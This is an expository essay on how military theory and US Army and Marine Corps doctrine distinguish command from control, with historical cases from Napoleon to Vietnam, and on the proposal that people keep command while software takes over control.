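# Command and control in military theory, and the proposal for human command with machine control

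## What command and control mean, and the claim to be tested

Command and control (C2) is the direction of military forces by a person with legal authority over them, together with the people, procedures and equipment needed to direct them. Command covers the authority to give orders, the intent behind them and responsibility for the results, while control covers the coordination and regulation of forces to carry out that intent. Armies, alliances and scholars have distinguished the two in different ways, and some have hardly distinguished them.

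The distinction between command and control has mattered more since Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) proposed dividing the two between people and software. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, they argued that commanders should keep command of their forces while software takes over much of the control, an arrangement they called "human command and machine control". Whether this keeps the old distinction or changes it depends on what the two words meant before.

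### A commander, a staff and a port

Suppose a general orders a commander to protect a port for ten days while supply ships unload there. The commander has a battalion of infantry, two patrol ships, a battery of anti-aircraft missiles, a few helicopters and a dozen drones. The enemy has missiles and can lay mines.

The general's instruction is an order, which the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines as a communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. It goes down the chain of command, the line of authority from a country's political leaders through successive commanders to the smallest unit. The battalion commander and the two ship captains at the port are the next links in the chain.

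The general has set the mission but has not defined success on the ground. The commander decides that supply ships must be able to enter, unload and leave throughout the ten days, and that the cranes must still work at the end. These requirements go into the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end. The Army wants it plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember, because they may have to act on it when the plan no longer fits the situation. William Slim, the British field marshal who fought the Japanese in Burma, recalled that during the war he never wrote an operation order himself except for the paragraph on intention, which he always drafted.

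Slim's staff wrote the rest of his orders, and the port commander's staff will write most of the orders for the port. A staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather reports, work out what is feasible and draft plans. The port commander's staff offers two courses of action, which are proposed plans that say which units do what, and how. The first keeps the ships close to the harbor, under cover of the missile battery, which is safer for the crews but leaves the enemy free to mine the approaches. The second sends the ships and drones out to hunt for minelayers but leaves the quays more exposed.

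The staff can estimate the danger in each plan, but the commander has to decide whether to accept it. In the Army's terms, this means weighing risk to the force and risk to the mission against the expected gain. Under Army rules, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. If the commander sends the ships out and a mine sinks one, the commander answers for the loss, even if a major on the staff thought of the plan and the ship's captain chose the course.

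After the choice, operations officers have to make the plan work hour by hour, which is control in the ordinary sense. They give the helicopters a corridor that the missile battery will not fire into. They allot radio frequencies, time the drone flights so that one aircraft is always over the channel, and send the ships fuel before they run short. Much of this is what soldiers call deconfliction, keeping friendly units out of one another's way.

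Approaches to command and control differ in how much superiors decide. In one approach, called mission command, superiors set the goal and explain its purpose, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under mission command, a captain who loses radio contact and then sights a minelayer would attack it without waiting for permission.

### Where the words came from

Commanders worked this way long before anyone had terms for it. In 1778 American commissioners told the naval captain John Paul Jones to distress the enemy "in the manner you shall judge best", and Jones chose to raid the English harbor of Whitehaven with small boats. Friedman and Garard (2020), in *Clarifying Command*, find both parts of mission command in the commissioners' instructions, an aim and the freedom to choose the method.

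The phrase "command and control" is much newer than the word "command". In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), the Canadian defense scientists Pigeau and McCann say they believe it appeared in the 1960s with the spread of information technology. Earlier writers spoke of command, or treated it as part of "generalship", the title of a 1936 book by the British officer J.F.C. Fuller. Part of their evidence came from the historian Alan English, who had examined a lecture on higher command that Slim gave to American staff officers in April 1952. Slim talked at length about command and how to organize a headquarters but never used the word "control".

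One lecture is weak evidence, and the word "control" was already in use. Slim's contemporary Archibald Wavell, in a passage from a 1953 book that the U.S. Army quotes, warned commanders never to try to control a battle by staying at headquarters. But generals of that generation seem not to have treated control as a second function, named separately from command.

Official papers are firmer evidence for the 1960s date. Curts and Campbell (2006), in *Rethinking Command & Control*, cite a US Defense Department directive of October 16, 1962, on the concept of operations for a "World-Wide Military Command and Control System". The system was meant to carry warnings to the president and the secretary of defense, and their instructions to the forces. In practice, during the 1960s it was a loose federation of nearly 160 computer systems at 81 locations.

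An episode from June 1967 shows why planners came to see control as a problem in its own right. During the war between Israel and Egypt, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a reconnaissance ship, the USS *Liberty*, to move further from the coast. Five high-priority messages went out over the worldwide system, but none reached the ship for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli aircraft and patrol boats had attacked it, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans. The Joint Chiefs had the authority to move the ship and had decided to do so, but they had no working means of getting the order to it.

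### Definitions that lean on each other

Official glossaries do not clearly distinguish command from control. In 1988 NATO defined command as an individual's authority for the "direction, coordination, and control" of military forces. It defined control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organizations, or of organizations not normally under his command. Each definition relies on the other term, and Pigeau and McCann call them circular and redundant. They add that NATO's definition of "command and control" merely restates its definition of control at greater length.

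American definitions have the same fault. In 2019 the U.S. Army still used a joint definition of C2 as a commander's exercise of "authority and direction", and its account of command lists controlling forces as part of command. Readers therefore can't tell what would remain of command without control.

NATO has since written another definition of C2, dated June 30, 2017. It is the only one on which the members agree, the alliance's Command and Control Centre of Excellence reported in *Mapping of C2* (2020). It describes C2 as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and in implementing orders. This wording avoids circularity, but only by defining the phrase as a whole, without distinguishing command from control. The definition appears in a glossary for communication and information systems, and the center's staff found it remarkable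 that the alliance had not carried it over into doctrine.

Friedman and Garard trace the abbreviation's growth from C2 to C4ISR, which adds communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and then to C5ISR, in which the fifth C may mean cyber, combat systems or cryptology. They complain that people now mistake the equipment for the activity of command and control.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "control", which different bodies use for quite different things.

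The U.S. Army treats control as the process of regulating forces, and functions such as intelligence and supply, to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. The helicopter corridor and the fuel deliveries at the port are examples of such control.

The US Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* (1996), better known as *MCDP 6*, uses "control" to mean feedback. In the traditional view, command and control both run from the top of an organization to the bottom. In the manual, command goes out from the commander and control comes back, as a continuous flow of information that lets the commander compare the situation with the goal and adjust. Suppose a drone at the port finds mines by the western breakwater, and the commander moves a patrol ship there. The drone's report is the control, because it shaped the commander's next decision. The idea comes from the mathematician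 Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics and from the lectures of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Friedman and Garard suggest that most of the US military should think in terms of "command and feedback", with exceptions such as nuclear weapons. Pigeau and McCann object that the kind of feedback found in a thermostat is only one part of military control, which also includes rules of engagement, military law and the organization of units.

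NATO's 1988 definition makes control a kind of authority, narrower than command. Suppose an air force lends a port commander a fighter squadron for a week. The port commander may assign its missions, while the squadron's own superiors still handle its discipline and promotions. The port commander has control of the squadron but not command of it, and keeps that control even on a day when the pilots are given nothing to do.

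The notes to *MCDP 6* quote a harsher definition from a US joint dictionary, in which control means physical or psychological pressure to make people respond as directed. The Marines doubt that this describes war, because no senior commander can move frightened, widely scattered people like chess pieces.

Some writers on automation complicate the terms further by using "control" for what people must keep, whereas in the slogan of human command and machine control it means what people hand over to machines. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, a Marine Corps University article, predicts that the decision phase of operations will still need a human "on the loop", supervising and able to step in, to control what happens.

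### The claim and its two readings

The claim is that people can keep command while machines take over control. In Clark and colleagues' version, the port commander would still decide the overall approach, then give the software a task order, such as keeping the channel free of mines, with a stated priority and level of risk. The software would match available units to the task and propose a course of action, which the commander could accept or send back with changed instructions. Proponents argue that people contribute flexibility and creative insight, while machines contribute speed and can handle many units at once. At first, commanders would scrutinize every proposal. They might accept the software's recommendations more readily as it built up a record, and it might eventually send out the orders for a plan once the commander had chosen one.

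The idea of sharing C2 between people and computers predates 2020. In 1996, the U.S. Marine Corps observed that some C2 tasks, such as steering a missile in flight, happen too fast for anyone but a computer, while others, such as devising strategy, need so much judgment that only experienced people can do them. But the Marines sorted tasks by speed and judgment rather than assigning command to people and control to machines.

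The strength of the newer claim depends on what "control" means. If control means regulation, the software takes over scheduling and matching, which staffs already do with computers. If it means feedback, machine control could be just better reports to the commander, or software that reacts to those reports by itself. If it means authority, the claim is very strong, because a machine would hold a legal power over units that, under NATO's definition, carries responsibility for implementing orders.

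On one reading, the proposal preserves the old separation between command and control. Commanders have long relied on others to work out the details, and Slim remained in command even though someone else wrote his orders. If the port commander still sets the intent, chooses the plan and answers for the sunken ship, the software has replaced part of the staff without changing the commander's position.

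The rival reading is that the proposal redefines both words. In the U.S. Army's account, command and control are two functions within one person's job. Commanders exercise control themselves, with the staff's help, and the captains at the port do some of each all day. Clark and colleagues instead divide the two functions between people and software. "Control" would then include much of the work of deciding how to carry out a task, which mission command leaves to subordinate commanders, and a program would do that work. "Command" would mean only setting tasks and approving plans. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a US policy organization, expects digital tools to shape every component of both functions. It also warns that accountability may diffuse as layers of human and machine decisions combine in opaque ways, which would be a problem for any theory that assigns all responsibility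 to humans.

Clark and colleagues use the term general AI for a system that would determine which tasks to do, write its own task orders and then approve the plan, and their proposal does not call for one. Many decisions fall between timing drone flights and choosing the aims of a campaign. Clark and colleagues assign many of these to control, though not all earlier soldiers and theorists did.

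## Command as the management of uncertainty, from Napoleon to Vietnam

How much a commander should decide, rather than leave to others, depends partly on how much the commander can know. The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld made this the central problem of command in *Command in War* (1985). He described the history of command as "an endless quest for certainty", a line quoted in the Australian Army article *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*. Commanders want certainty about the enemy and the battlefield. They also want it about their own forces, as *The Art of Successful Command*, Israel Defense's review of van Creveld's book, notes.

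Van Creveld argued that an organization with less information than its task demands can respond in only two ways. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can redesign itself and the task so that it can work with less. He held that an organization that does neither will perform worse. The Marine Corps manual quotes the passage at the head of its chapter *Command and Control Theory*.

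At the port described earlier, the first response would mean more drones, radios and staff officers, so that the commander could follow every boat. The second would mean giving each ship captain one channel to guard and a few drones to do it with. Headquarters would then need to know less about both channels, and neither captain would need to know much about the other's. But the commander could no longer easily move drones from a quiet channel to a busy one.

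Van Creveld preferred the second response. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that he advised dividing the task into parts and creating forces that can deal with each part semi-independently. He did not oppose technology, but he thought that all of it had limits and that armies had often advanced by getting around those limits through training, doctrine and organization. He wrote that the point was to discover what technology cannot do "and then proceed to do it nonetheless".

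### Napoleon's corps and his observers, 1806

In October 1806 Napoleon marched against Prussia with an army divided into corps. Each corps had its own infantry, cavalry and artillery under a commander, usually a marshal, and could fight alone until others arrived. Napoleon planned the campaign and directed the marches himself, but the corps commanders decided how to fight any enemy they met.

This was van Creveld's second response, but Napoleon used the first as well. *The Directed Telescope*, a U.S. Army study (Griffin, 1985), says that he found his subordinates' routine reports short of detail and sometimes biased, and that they often left out morale and leadership. So he also kept aides of general's rank and a group of six to thirteen junior officers, whom he sent to look for themselves. He once ordered an aide named Lebrun to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery,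 stores and hospitals, and on the rumors going around. Van Creveld called this practice the "directed telescope", in which the commander sends a trusted observer to examine one part of the army, the enemy or the terrain and report straight back. The Marine Corps recommends the technique but warns that commanders who misuse it can damage their subordinates' trust.

On October 14, 1806, Napoleon did not learn what was happening from either the reports or the aides. He attacked at Jena with most of his army, believing that he faced the whole Prussian force. According to History of War's *Battle of Jena, 14 October 1806*, he was fighting its flank guard while Marshal Davout, with a single corps, defeated the main Prussian army at Auerstedt to the north. In *Battle of Jena*, Jensen (2016) describes Napoleon returning to his tent to find one of Davout's aides waiting with the news.

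Davout won a battle that Napoleon did not know about, against more than twice his numbers, because his corps could fight without instructions. This is good evidence for van Creveld's view. But Marshal Bernadotte, who had the same freedom to act under this organization and was within earshot of both battles, kept to his last written orders and did not help Davout. The Prussians also made things easier for the French. According to the encyclopedia article *Battle of Jena–Auerstedt*, Prussia's main weakness that year was its senior command structure, in which three different officers held the post of chief of staff.

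### Moltke and the Prussian origins of mission command

Defeat led Prussia to rebuild its officer corps and general staff over the next decade or so. Helmuth von Moltke was chief of that staff when Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866. Railways let him assemble three armies along a front of several hundred kilometers, and the telegraph let him send orders to their headquarters from Berlin. He decided where the armies would assemble and converge, and left most decisions in between to their commanders.

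The decisive battle, at Königgrätz on July 3, began as a subordinate's idea. Prince Friedrich Karl, who led the First Army, found the Austrians nearby on the evening of July 2 and planned to attack them in the morning. Moltke approved the plan and enlarged it by ordering the Second Army to march on the Austrian flank. No telegraph line reached that army's headquarters, so an officer carried the order through the night on horseback. The First Army and a neighboring army then fought a larger Austrian force for hours before the Second Army arrived and decided the battle.

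Moltke had kept central control of the aim and how the armies came together, but left the fighting to others. In instructions for senior commanders three years later, he advised that the higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding the detail it needed. More than a century afterward, the American colonel Boyd set out his own theory in the briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987). It included Moltke's "directives" of few words in a short list of historical examples for achieving effective command and control.

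The Prussian practice became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces today's mission command back to it, and NATO now treats mission command as its overall philosophy. The campaign of 1866 shows how much risk a senior commander must accept when using this method. Had the Second Army marched slowly, Moltke could have done little about it, and the First Army might have lost. Delegation alone does not explain the Prussian victory, because Prussian infantry also carried a breech-loading rifle that fired several times faster than the Austrian muzzle-loader.

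### The Somme by timetable, 1916

Van Creveld called his chapter on the First World War "The Timetable War", and the British plan for the Somme fits the title. After a week's bombardment, the infantry were to leave their trenches on the morning of July 1, 1916, and advance from one German line to the next while the artillery shifted its fire forward at fixed times. Headquarters decided the pace of the attack as well as its objectives, and battalion officers had little power to change the plan once the attack had begun.

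The generals fixed so much beforehand because they could not follow the battle from headquarters. Telephone cables ran up to the British front line, but beyond it messages depended largely on runners, signal lamps and pigeons. Some men of the 36th (Ulster) Division got ahead of the schedule and had to lie in the open in front of a German trench because their own guns were still firing on it. The British lost more than 57,000 men killed, wounded, missing or captured that day, including over 19,000 dead.

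Military History Online's *'Lions Led by Donkeys'* blames a plan built on "flawed assumptions and rigid control". The two faults are hard to separate. The British assumed that the bombardment would cut the barbed wire and kill the defenders, but in many places it did neither, so even a battalion with complete freedom to act would have met uncut wire and machine guns there.

Historians have also disputed the view that the British army was unwilling to change. The Western Front Association's *Command and Control on the Western Front* describes a collection of essays, edited by Gary Sheffield and Dan Todman, that uses the original records to reassess British command at every level. According to the association's *We Have Been Here Before*, the army had aspired to central intent and decentralized execution in small prewar campaigns on India's frontier, though it did not always achieve them. Hall's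 *Missed Signals?* draws on little-used archives to reject the charge that the high command failed to modernize its communications when it could have. In *Technological Adaptation in a Global Conflict*, he finds that the army adapted its communications remarkably well in theaters beyond the Western Front.

If Hall is right, the generals deserve less blame for their lack of information. Van Creveld's argument still holds, since he wants armies to delegate precisely when communications are poor. The artillery is a harder problem for him, because dividing a task works poorly when the parts depend closely on each other. Gunners who could neither see nor hear the infantry needed an agreed schedule to avoid killing them. Napoleon could leave Davout to fight a separate battle because a corps had its own guns, but on the Somme an infantry battalion depended from minute to minute on batteries miles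 behind it.

### Helicopters over Vietnam

The Americans in Vietnam had the communications that the British had lacked. Pigeau and McCann quote van Creveld's description of a "hapless company commander" in a firefight, with the battalion commander watching him from a helicopter, the brigade commander watching from about a thousand feet higher, and the division commander circling above them both. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), an article on a popular military website, adds that by the 1960s the White House could telephone a battalion commander in the bush, and that the men on the ground much disliked the advice and orders from overhead.

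The army had formally delegated the fight to the company commander, but each superior could take back any part of it at any moment, and the commander had to answer questions while directing his men. His superiors knew more than any general on the Somme had, but they saw the battle from the air and could not judge what the soldiers below were able to do.

Neither source gives any measure of how often this happened. A commander overhead could also be useful. In the Ia Drang valley in November 1965, Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore led his battalion from the ground while his operations officer coordinated supporting fire from a helicopter. Helicopters made interference possible, but the people aboard determined whether it happened.

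They may also have had motives other than a wish for certainty. In his book *Command*, the British historian Lawrence Freedman treats command as inherently political, as RAND's *Book Review* (2024) observes. A president who already knows enough about a battle may still telephone a battalion because a blunder there could have consequences in Washington, and better information would not stop such calls.

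### Shared ideas in place of messages

Boyd's briefing opens with American failures of the 1970s and early 1980s, including the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, which ended at a desert landing site. Boyd thought the military establishment had responded by calling for more sensors, computers, satellites and displays, all tied into one giant system. This was the first response to uncertainty that van Creveld described, and Boyd thought the establishment was mistaking hardware for a solution.

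He proposed relying on what people understand without being told. Officers who have faced many different situations together come to see new ones in similar ways, and they learn to trust one another. If two captains at the port had trained like this, one could see the other turn toward the breakwater, guess why, and cover the gap. Neither would have to explain or ask permission, which would save time and leave the enemy no message to intercept.

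Boyd first tried to fit this into the usual terms. He used "control" to mean feedback, as the Marines later did, and added that it should be invisible and not interfere with the force. He then decided that the word did not fit, because it ordinarily means to regulate or restrain. He traced it to a medieval Latin term for a counter-roll, a list to check things against. He concluded that "command and control" stood for a rigid, top-down way of thinking that stifles people's ability to deal with uncertainty, and gave the Somme as his first example. He suggested renaming the briefing "Appreciation and leadership", where appreciation means perceiving clearly what is going on and what it is worth.

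The briefing is a set of slides that lists most of its cases without analyzing them. At least one case, a 1978 mobilization exercise called Nifty Nugget, fits the argument badly. It went wrong in large part because the agencies responsible for transport did not work together, and the Pentagon responded by creating a joint agency to coordinate them. Boyd also uses Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics to argue that an inward-looking organization falls into confusion, but these are only analogies and do not prove anything about headquarters.

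Builder and colleagues define more exactly what commanders and subordinates need to share, which they call a command concept. It is a vision of a coming operation that informs the decisions made during it. A good one covers the terrain, the time available, what the enemy is trying to do, the signs that the concept is failing, and how to respond to them. Ideally, the commander could explain the concept and leave before the battle without affecting the outcome. Any information the force needs from its commander during the fighting points to a flaw or gap in the concept or in how the commander conveyed it.

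On this theory, reports matter when they might change the commander's mind. If the port commander expects boats to lay the mines, a tenth report of an empty channel adds little, but a report of aircraft dropping mines could require a new plan for the whole defense.

Builder and colleagues used this theory to attack models that treat a commander as a box receiving and sending messages. In one such model, published by J. S. Lawson in 1981, a headquarters senses its environment, compares it with a desired state, decides and acts. They remark that the diagram could equally describe a thermostat. They grant that such models give a sound account of control, but write that the models leave out command, whose human elements no computer program can capture. Their RAND study thus separated the work that engineers could model from the work that they could not, two decades before Clark and colleagues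 divided it between people and software.

The evidence for command concepts comes from six battles. Admiral Nimitz at Midway in 1942 and General MacArthur at Inchon in 1950 come close to the ideal. At Arnhem and the other Dutch bridges in 1944, Field Marshal Montgomery had a clear but unsound concept, and his side ignored correct intelligence. However, the researchers chose the cases partly out of personal interest, and where a commander had left no explicit concept, they inferred an ideal one afterward, which hindsight could influence. They also contradict themselves about General Guderian, who broke through the French line at Sedan in 1940. Their summary lists him among commanders without a clearly expressed concept, while a later chapter calls the concept at Sedan "well-developed and fully articulated". If the summary is right, Guderian won by relying on doctrine and training, which is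 closer to Boyd's theory than to theirs.

### How far the cases carry the thesis

Van Creveld's cases strongly support the modest claim that an army can win while its commander is badly informed and can fight badly despite excellent communications. They give less support to the idea that armies choose between his two responses to uncertainty. Napoleon gave his corps independence but also sent out observers. Moltke delegated the fighting but used every telegraph line he had. The Marine Corps, which favors delegation, treats detailed control and mission command as the ends of a spectrum and says that no commander relies entirely on either.

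The four campaigns are also a narrow base of evidence. All were fought mainly on land, and in each, weapons, numbers or the enemy's mistakes could explain much of the result. An article from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, argues that Napoleon was a conventional thinker whose talents came mostly from hard work. That would make his victories weaker evidence for any particular system of command. Delegation may suit other kinds of operation less well. Even the Marines accept that detailed control can be right for procedural or technical tasks, which include much of the scheduling and deconfliction that staffs do at a port.

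### What better information technology changes

In the Sinai in 1967, Yeshayahu Gavish, who commanded Israel's southern front, wanted to use radio to learn more about the battle without making more of the decisions himself. In van Creveld's account, which Boyd quotes, a radio network linked Gavish with his three division commanders and them with one another. A signals staff listened to the divisions' own networks around the clock, and officers on half-tracks followed two of the divisions and reported directly to him. Once, by listening in himself, he corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. He still spent most of his time visiting units, because he wanted to see his subordinates' faces and hear their voices.

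The blog post *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, on Slightly East of New, says that mission command requires a directed telescope. One plausible reason is that a superior who can check quietly has less cause to interrupt. But the superior can use the same means to interrupt. Pigeau and McCann note that shared digital pictures of an operation, central to the later theory of network-centric warfare, are meant to help subordinates act on their own, but that technology has historically also encouraged superiors to over-control.

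Hepworth and colleagues expect the first effect to be stronger. They argue that as data multiply, armies are moving toward decentralized approaches to cope with the volume. Vietnam gives reason to doubt this, because a general could interfere in one firefight without absorbing all the information in the theater. Their argument is weaker still if software can process reports from every unit, since headquarters then loses one of the practical reasons for delegating. Whether it leaves subordinates alone will depend more on its rules and habits. Moltke had to trust the commander of the Second Army on the night before Königgrätz because he had no telegraph line to it, whereas a general with a working link to every ship and drone could choose whether to delegate.

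## The art of command and the science of control in US doctrine

Builder and his colleagues at RAND argued in 1999 that engineers could model control but not command. Four years later, the U.S. Army drew a similar contrast in its doctrine, the official guidance for its officers, by calling command an art and control a science. This seems to support giving control to software, because a science sounds like something a computer could carry out. Whether the Army meant that depends on what it classed as command and what it classed as control.

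### The 2003 manual

The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0*, an August 2003 field manual on C2 for units of corps size and below, defined command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. The Army has kept that definition ever since. Control already meant regulating forces in line with the commander's intent. Mission command was the Army's chosen way of exercising C2 rather than a term for C2 as a whole.

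The manual's chapter on command covers the "art of command", and its chapter on control covers the "science of control". But the next chapter, on the commander's role, begins with how to combine the two. The U.S. Army expected one person to practice both. The same chapter also makes the commander responsible for creating a good climate in the unit and training subordinates. Two appendixes cover the organization and duties of the staff.

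The Army illustrated command with the encirclement of German forces in the Ruhr in 1945, and control with Austerlitz, where Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians in 1805. Austerlitz is Napoleon's most admired battle, so the Army evidently saw control as something a great general does himself rather than as clerical work. It used both examples again in 2019.

### Definitions and lists, 2012 and 2019

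In May 2012 the U.S. Army replaced its field manual with a short publication, *ADP 6-0*, and a longer companion, *ADRP 6-0*. The Army defined the art of command as using authority with creativity and skill, by making timely decisions and leading people. It defined the science of control as the systems and procedures that improve the commander's understanding and help accomplish the mission. Commanders and staffs were to apply this science to the limits on what units can do, such as how fast they move, how much fuel they burn and what the law allows.

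At the port, the science of control would include calculating how long a patrol ship can stay at sea on one load of fuel, while the art of command would include judging whether its crew can search for another night after six without proper sleep.

The Army's lists changed between the 2012 manuals and the 2019 edition:

| | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of command | Authority, decision making, leadership | Authority, responsibility, decision making, leadership |
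| Elements of control | Information, communication, structure, degree of control | Direction, feedback, information, communication |
| What the commander does | Drives planning, preparation, execution and assessment; builds teams; informs and influences audiences | Assesses the situation, decides, directs action, and gives purpose and motivation |
| What the staff does | Carries out planning, preparation, execution and assessment; manages information; coordinates public messages and cyber and electronic activities | Supports the commander's decisions, assists subordinate units, keeps outside organizations informed |

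*The Way the Army Fights Today* (Caslen, 2011) separates command from control more sharply than the 2012 manuals do. Its diagram of mission command puts the commander's tasks under the art of command and the staff's tasks under the science of control. Replacing the staff in that diagram with software would produce something close to human command with machine control.

The division is less clean in the U.S. Army's 2012 manuals. They had the commander lead the staff's tasks, and they added five more tasks for the commander to lead and the staff to support. The five included even airspace control, one of the most technical jobs in a headquarters. At the port, this would include keeping the helicopters out of the missile battery's fire.

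### Two changes of name

By 2012 the Army had also stopped using "command and control" as the name of the whole function. The change began in October 2010 with *U.S. Army Functional Concept for Mission Command, 2016-2028* (2010), a paper from TRADOC, the Army's training and doctrine command. The paper replaced command and control with mission command as one of the "warfighting functions", the groups of related tasks into which the Army divides its work. Pedersen (2010), in *Mission Command*, called the new meaning a dramatic expansion of the old one. The Army adopted the change in a February 2011 update to its main operations manual.

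The stated reason was to put people ahead of equipment. The U.S. Army's notice of the update, *Release of Change 1, Field Manual 3-0, Operations* (2011), described the human dimension as having taken precedence over technology. Caslen, then a major general, likewise contrasted the human dimension with "processes and technological solutions". He presented the change that month at a panel discussion titled "Network Enabled Mission Command", according to the Association of the United States Army's report *Change to FM 3-0 reflects ‘Campaign of Learning’*.

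The new name soon had too many meanings. In 2012 "mission command" stood for a philosophy of giving subordinates freedom to act, for a warfighting function, and for a system of people, networks and equipment that included the generators and lighting at a command post. The US Army also defined it as "the exercise of authority and direction by the commander", followed by phrases about mission orders and initiative. The US joint definition of command and control begins with almost the same words. If mission command means all of command and control, a general who dictates every movement is also practicing it, and the term no longer distinguishes one style of command from another.

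In 2019 the U.S. Army reversed the change and gave this confusion as its main reason. It conceded that mission command had replaced command and control but in practice often meant the same thing, and that leaders of different generations had come to expect different things from it. For example, Payne writes in *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* that senior leaders still expected to keep a good deal of control, while their subordinates looked forward to more autonomy. The Army also wanted to use the same vocabulary as the other US services and its allies, which had all kept the term "command and control". Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, connect this with the Army's renewed focus on large-scale combat. Mission command again became the Army's approach to C2, and the manual regained its 2003 title, *Mission Command: Command and Control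 of Army Forces*.

In the same edition the Army stopped defining "art of command" and "science of control". It listed the change in a table of changed terms but gave no reason there. Payne welcomed the change, arguing that soldiers had never needed detailed definitions of such terms to practice mission command. The Army still calls command "more art than science" and control "more science than art", and it repeats most of the old definition of the art of command as ordinary prose.

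The 2019 edition still appears to be in force. In August 2026, The Lightning Press, a military publisher, listed it as the replacement for the 2012 manual on its product page *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)* and mentioned nothing newer. FM 6-0 is now a different manual, which gives commanders and staffs tactics and procedures for C2, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

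### Control from below

The Marine Corps distinguishes command from control differently, using "control" to mean feedback. *The Nature of Command and Control*, the opening chapter of its 1996 manual, bases command on authority, which comes partly from rank and law and partly from experience, reputation and personal example. Feedback can come from anywhere, including the most junior people in the force, so control flows up the chain of command as well as down. On this view, a lance corporal who radios in a situation report is helping to control the operation, and the general who changes the plan in response is as much "under control" as anyone else.

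The Marines thought precise control was impossible in battle. They wanted something closer to a basketball team, whose players cooperate willingly and adjust to one another as the game changes.

By 2019 the Army had moved some way toward this position by adding feedback to its elements of control and denying that C2 runs only from the top down. But feedback is just one of four elements, and control as a whole still means regulating the force. The Marines do not keep strictly to their own definition either. The same chapter refers to air traffic control and the fire control of weapons, where "control" plainly means directing things.

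Under the Marine definition, machine control has a meaning its proponents may not want. Software that chose which reports reached the port commander, and in what sequence, would control the commander in this sense, even if it never sent an order to a ship.

### Choosing what to measure

In 2012 the U.S. Army treated setting information requirements, or deciding what reports should cover, as part of the science of control. It wanted information to be accurate, timely, complete and precise, but these qualities conflict, since a complete report may arrive too late to use. The Army told commanders to balance art with science when weighing them. It also warned that commanders who demand everything overload their subordinates and discourage initiative.

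Suppose the port commander asks the staff whether the channel is safe. They could count the mines found each day, but a count of zero may mean that there are no mines or that the drones are searching badly. Counting hours of search would encourage drone crews to fly over the easiest water. Counting the ships that enter, unload and leave comes closest to what the commander wants to know, but it may reveal a failure only when a ship hits a mine. American headquarters in Vietnam had a similar problem and counted enemy dead. The totals were often inflated, and even accurate ones would not have shown who was winning.

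A program could collect any of these figures and schedule the drones to improve it. Which figure to use depends on the commander's purpose and on which failures would matter most. A capable AI system might propose a good figure and justify it, but it would then be interpreting the commander's intent as well as regulating forces.

### Making command routine

Some command tasks need hardly any judgment at the moment of action. The Marines, for example, count immediate-action drills as a form of command and control. A squad that has practiced its response to an ambush turns on the attackers before its leader has had time to think.

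The U.S. Army's 2012 account of the art of command even includes a procedure that a spreadsheet could follow, which the Army called analytic decision making. People draw up several courses of action, compare them against fixed criteria and select the best. The Army recommended this when there is time and a great deal of information to process, and noted that it gives inexperienced people a logical structure. The port commander could score the two plans for the patrol ships on the danger to the crews, the chance of keeping the channel clear and the exposure of the quays, and weight each criterion. Choosing a plan, a central act of command, would then be a matter of arithmetic.

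The commander still has to set the weights, just as somebody once had to design the ambush drill. Suppose the commander orders the missile battery to fire, without asking, at any aircraft that approaches the quays above a certain speed. The crew or a computer can apply this rule in seconds. The commander used judgment in choosing the rule, and will answer for it if the battery shoots down a friendly jet. Making the decision routine moves the judgment earlier, when the commander has more time to think but knows less about the particular aircraft.

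### Whether "science" meant automation

Art matches command and science matches control only roughly, because "art" and "science" describe how people think about a problem, while "command" and "control" describe what they do for the force. In 2012 the U.S. Army listed the degree of control, meaning how tightly a commander controls subordinates, under the science of control. But it also listed setting that degree under the art of command, as a use of the commander's judgment. In 2019 it removed the degree of control from the elements of control and called it part of the art of command. It added that control itself takes some art, because commanders have to judge their subordinates' abilities and allow for things going wrong.

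By "science" the Army meant objectivity, facts, empirical methods and analysis, all in the hands of commanders and staffs. It never equated science with automation. Some of what it included in the science of control in 2012 would have been poorly suited to a computer. For example, it advised commanders to notice gestures, sighs and body language when communicating, and it said the degree of control depends on how far they trust their subordinates. The Army expected less of its information systems, which were to process, store and distribute information so that the staff had less routine data to handle.

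Still, people who favor machine control can fairly argue that Army doctrine permits it, although the doctrine does not define control as work for machines. In 2019 the Army wrote that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform", but its definition of control contains no such condition. The Army also wrote that machines cannot precisely control war, but that remark covers the enemy and the public as well as friendly forces, so it does not rule out using software for narrower tasks such as scheduling helicopters.

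The Army argues for human command partly because command takes judgment. The Marines went further in *The Nature of Command and Control*, writing that human judgment, intuition and imagination were far superior to the analytical capacity of the most powerful computer. They were writing about the computers of 1996, so the comparison is weak evidence now. The Army's other argument is legal. Its regulations give command to an individual, who alone is responsible for what the unit does or fails to do. Better software could take over much of what the Army called art without changing that rule.

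## Command as human will, control as structure and process

In American doctrine, command is authority that a person lawfully holds. Pigeau and McCann instead tied command to creativity and will, which they believed only people have. Under their theory, a private can command and a general may only be controlling, but a machine can never command.

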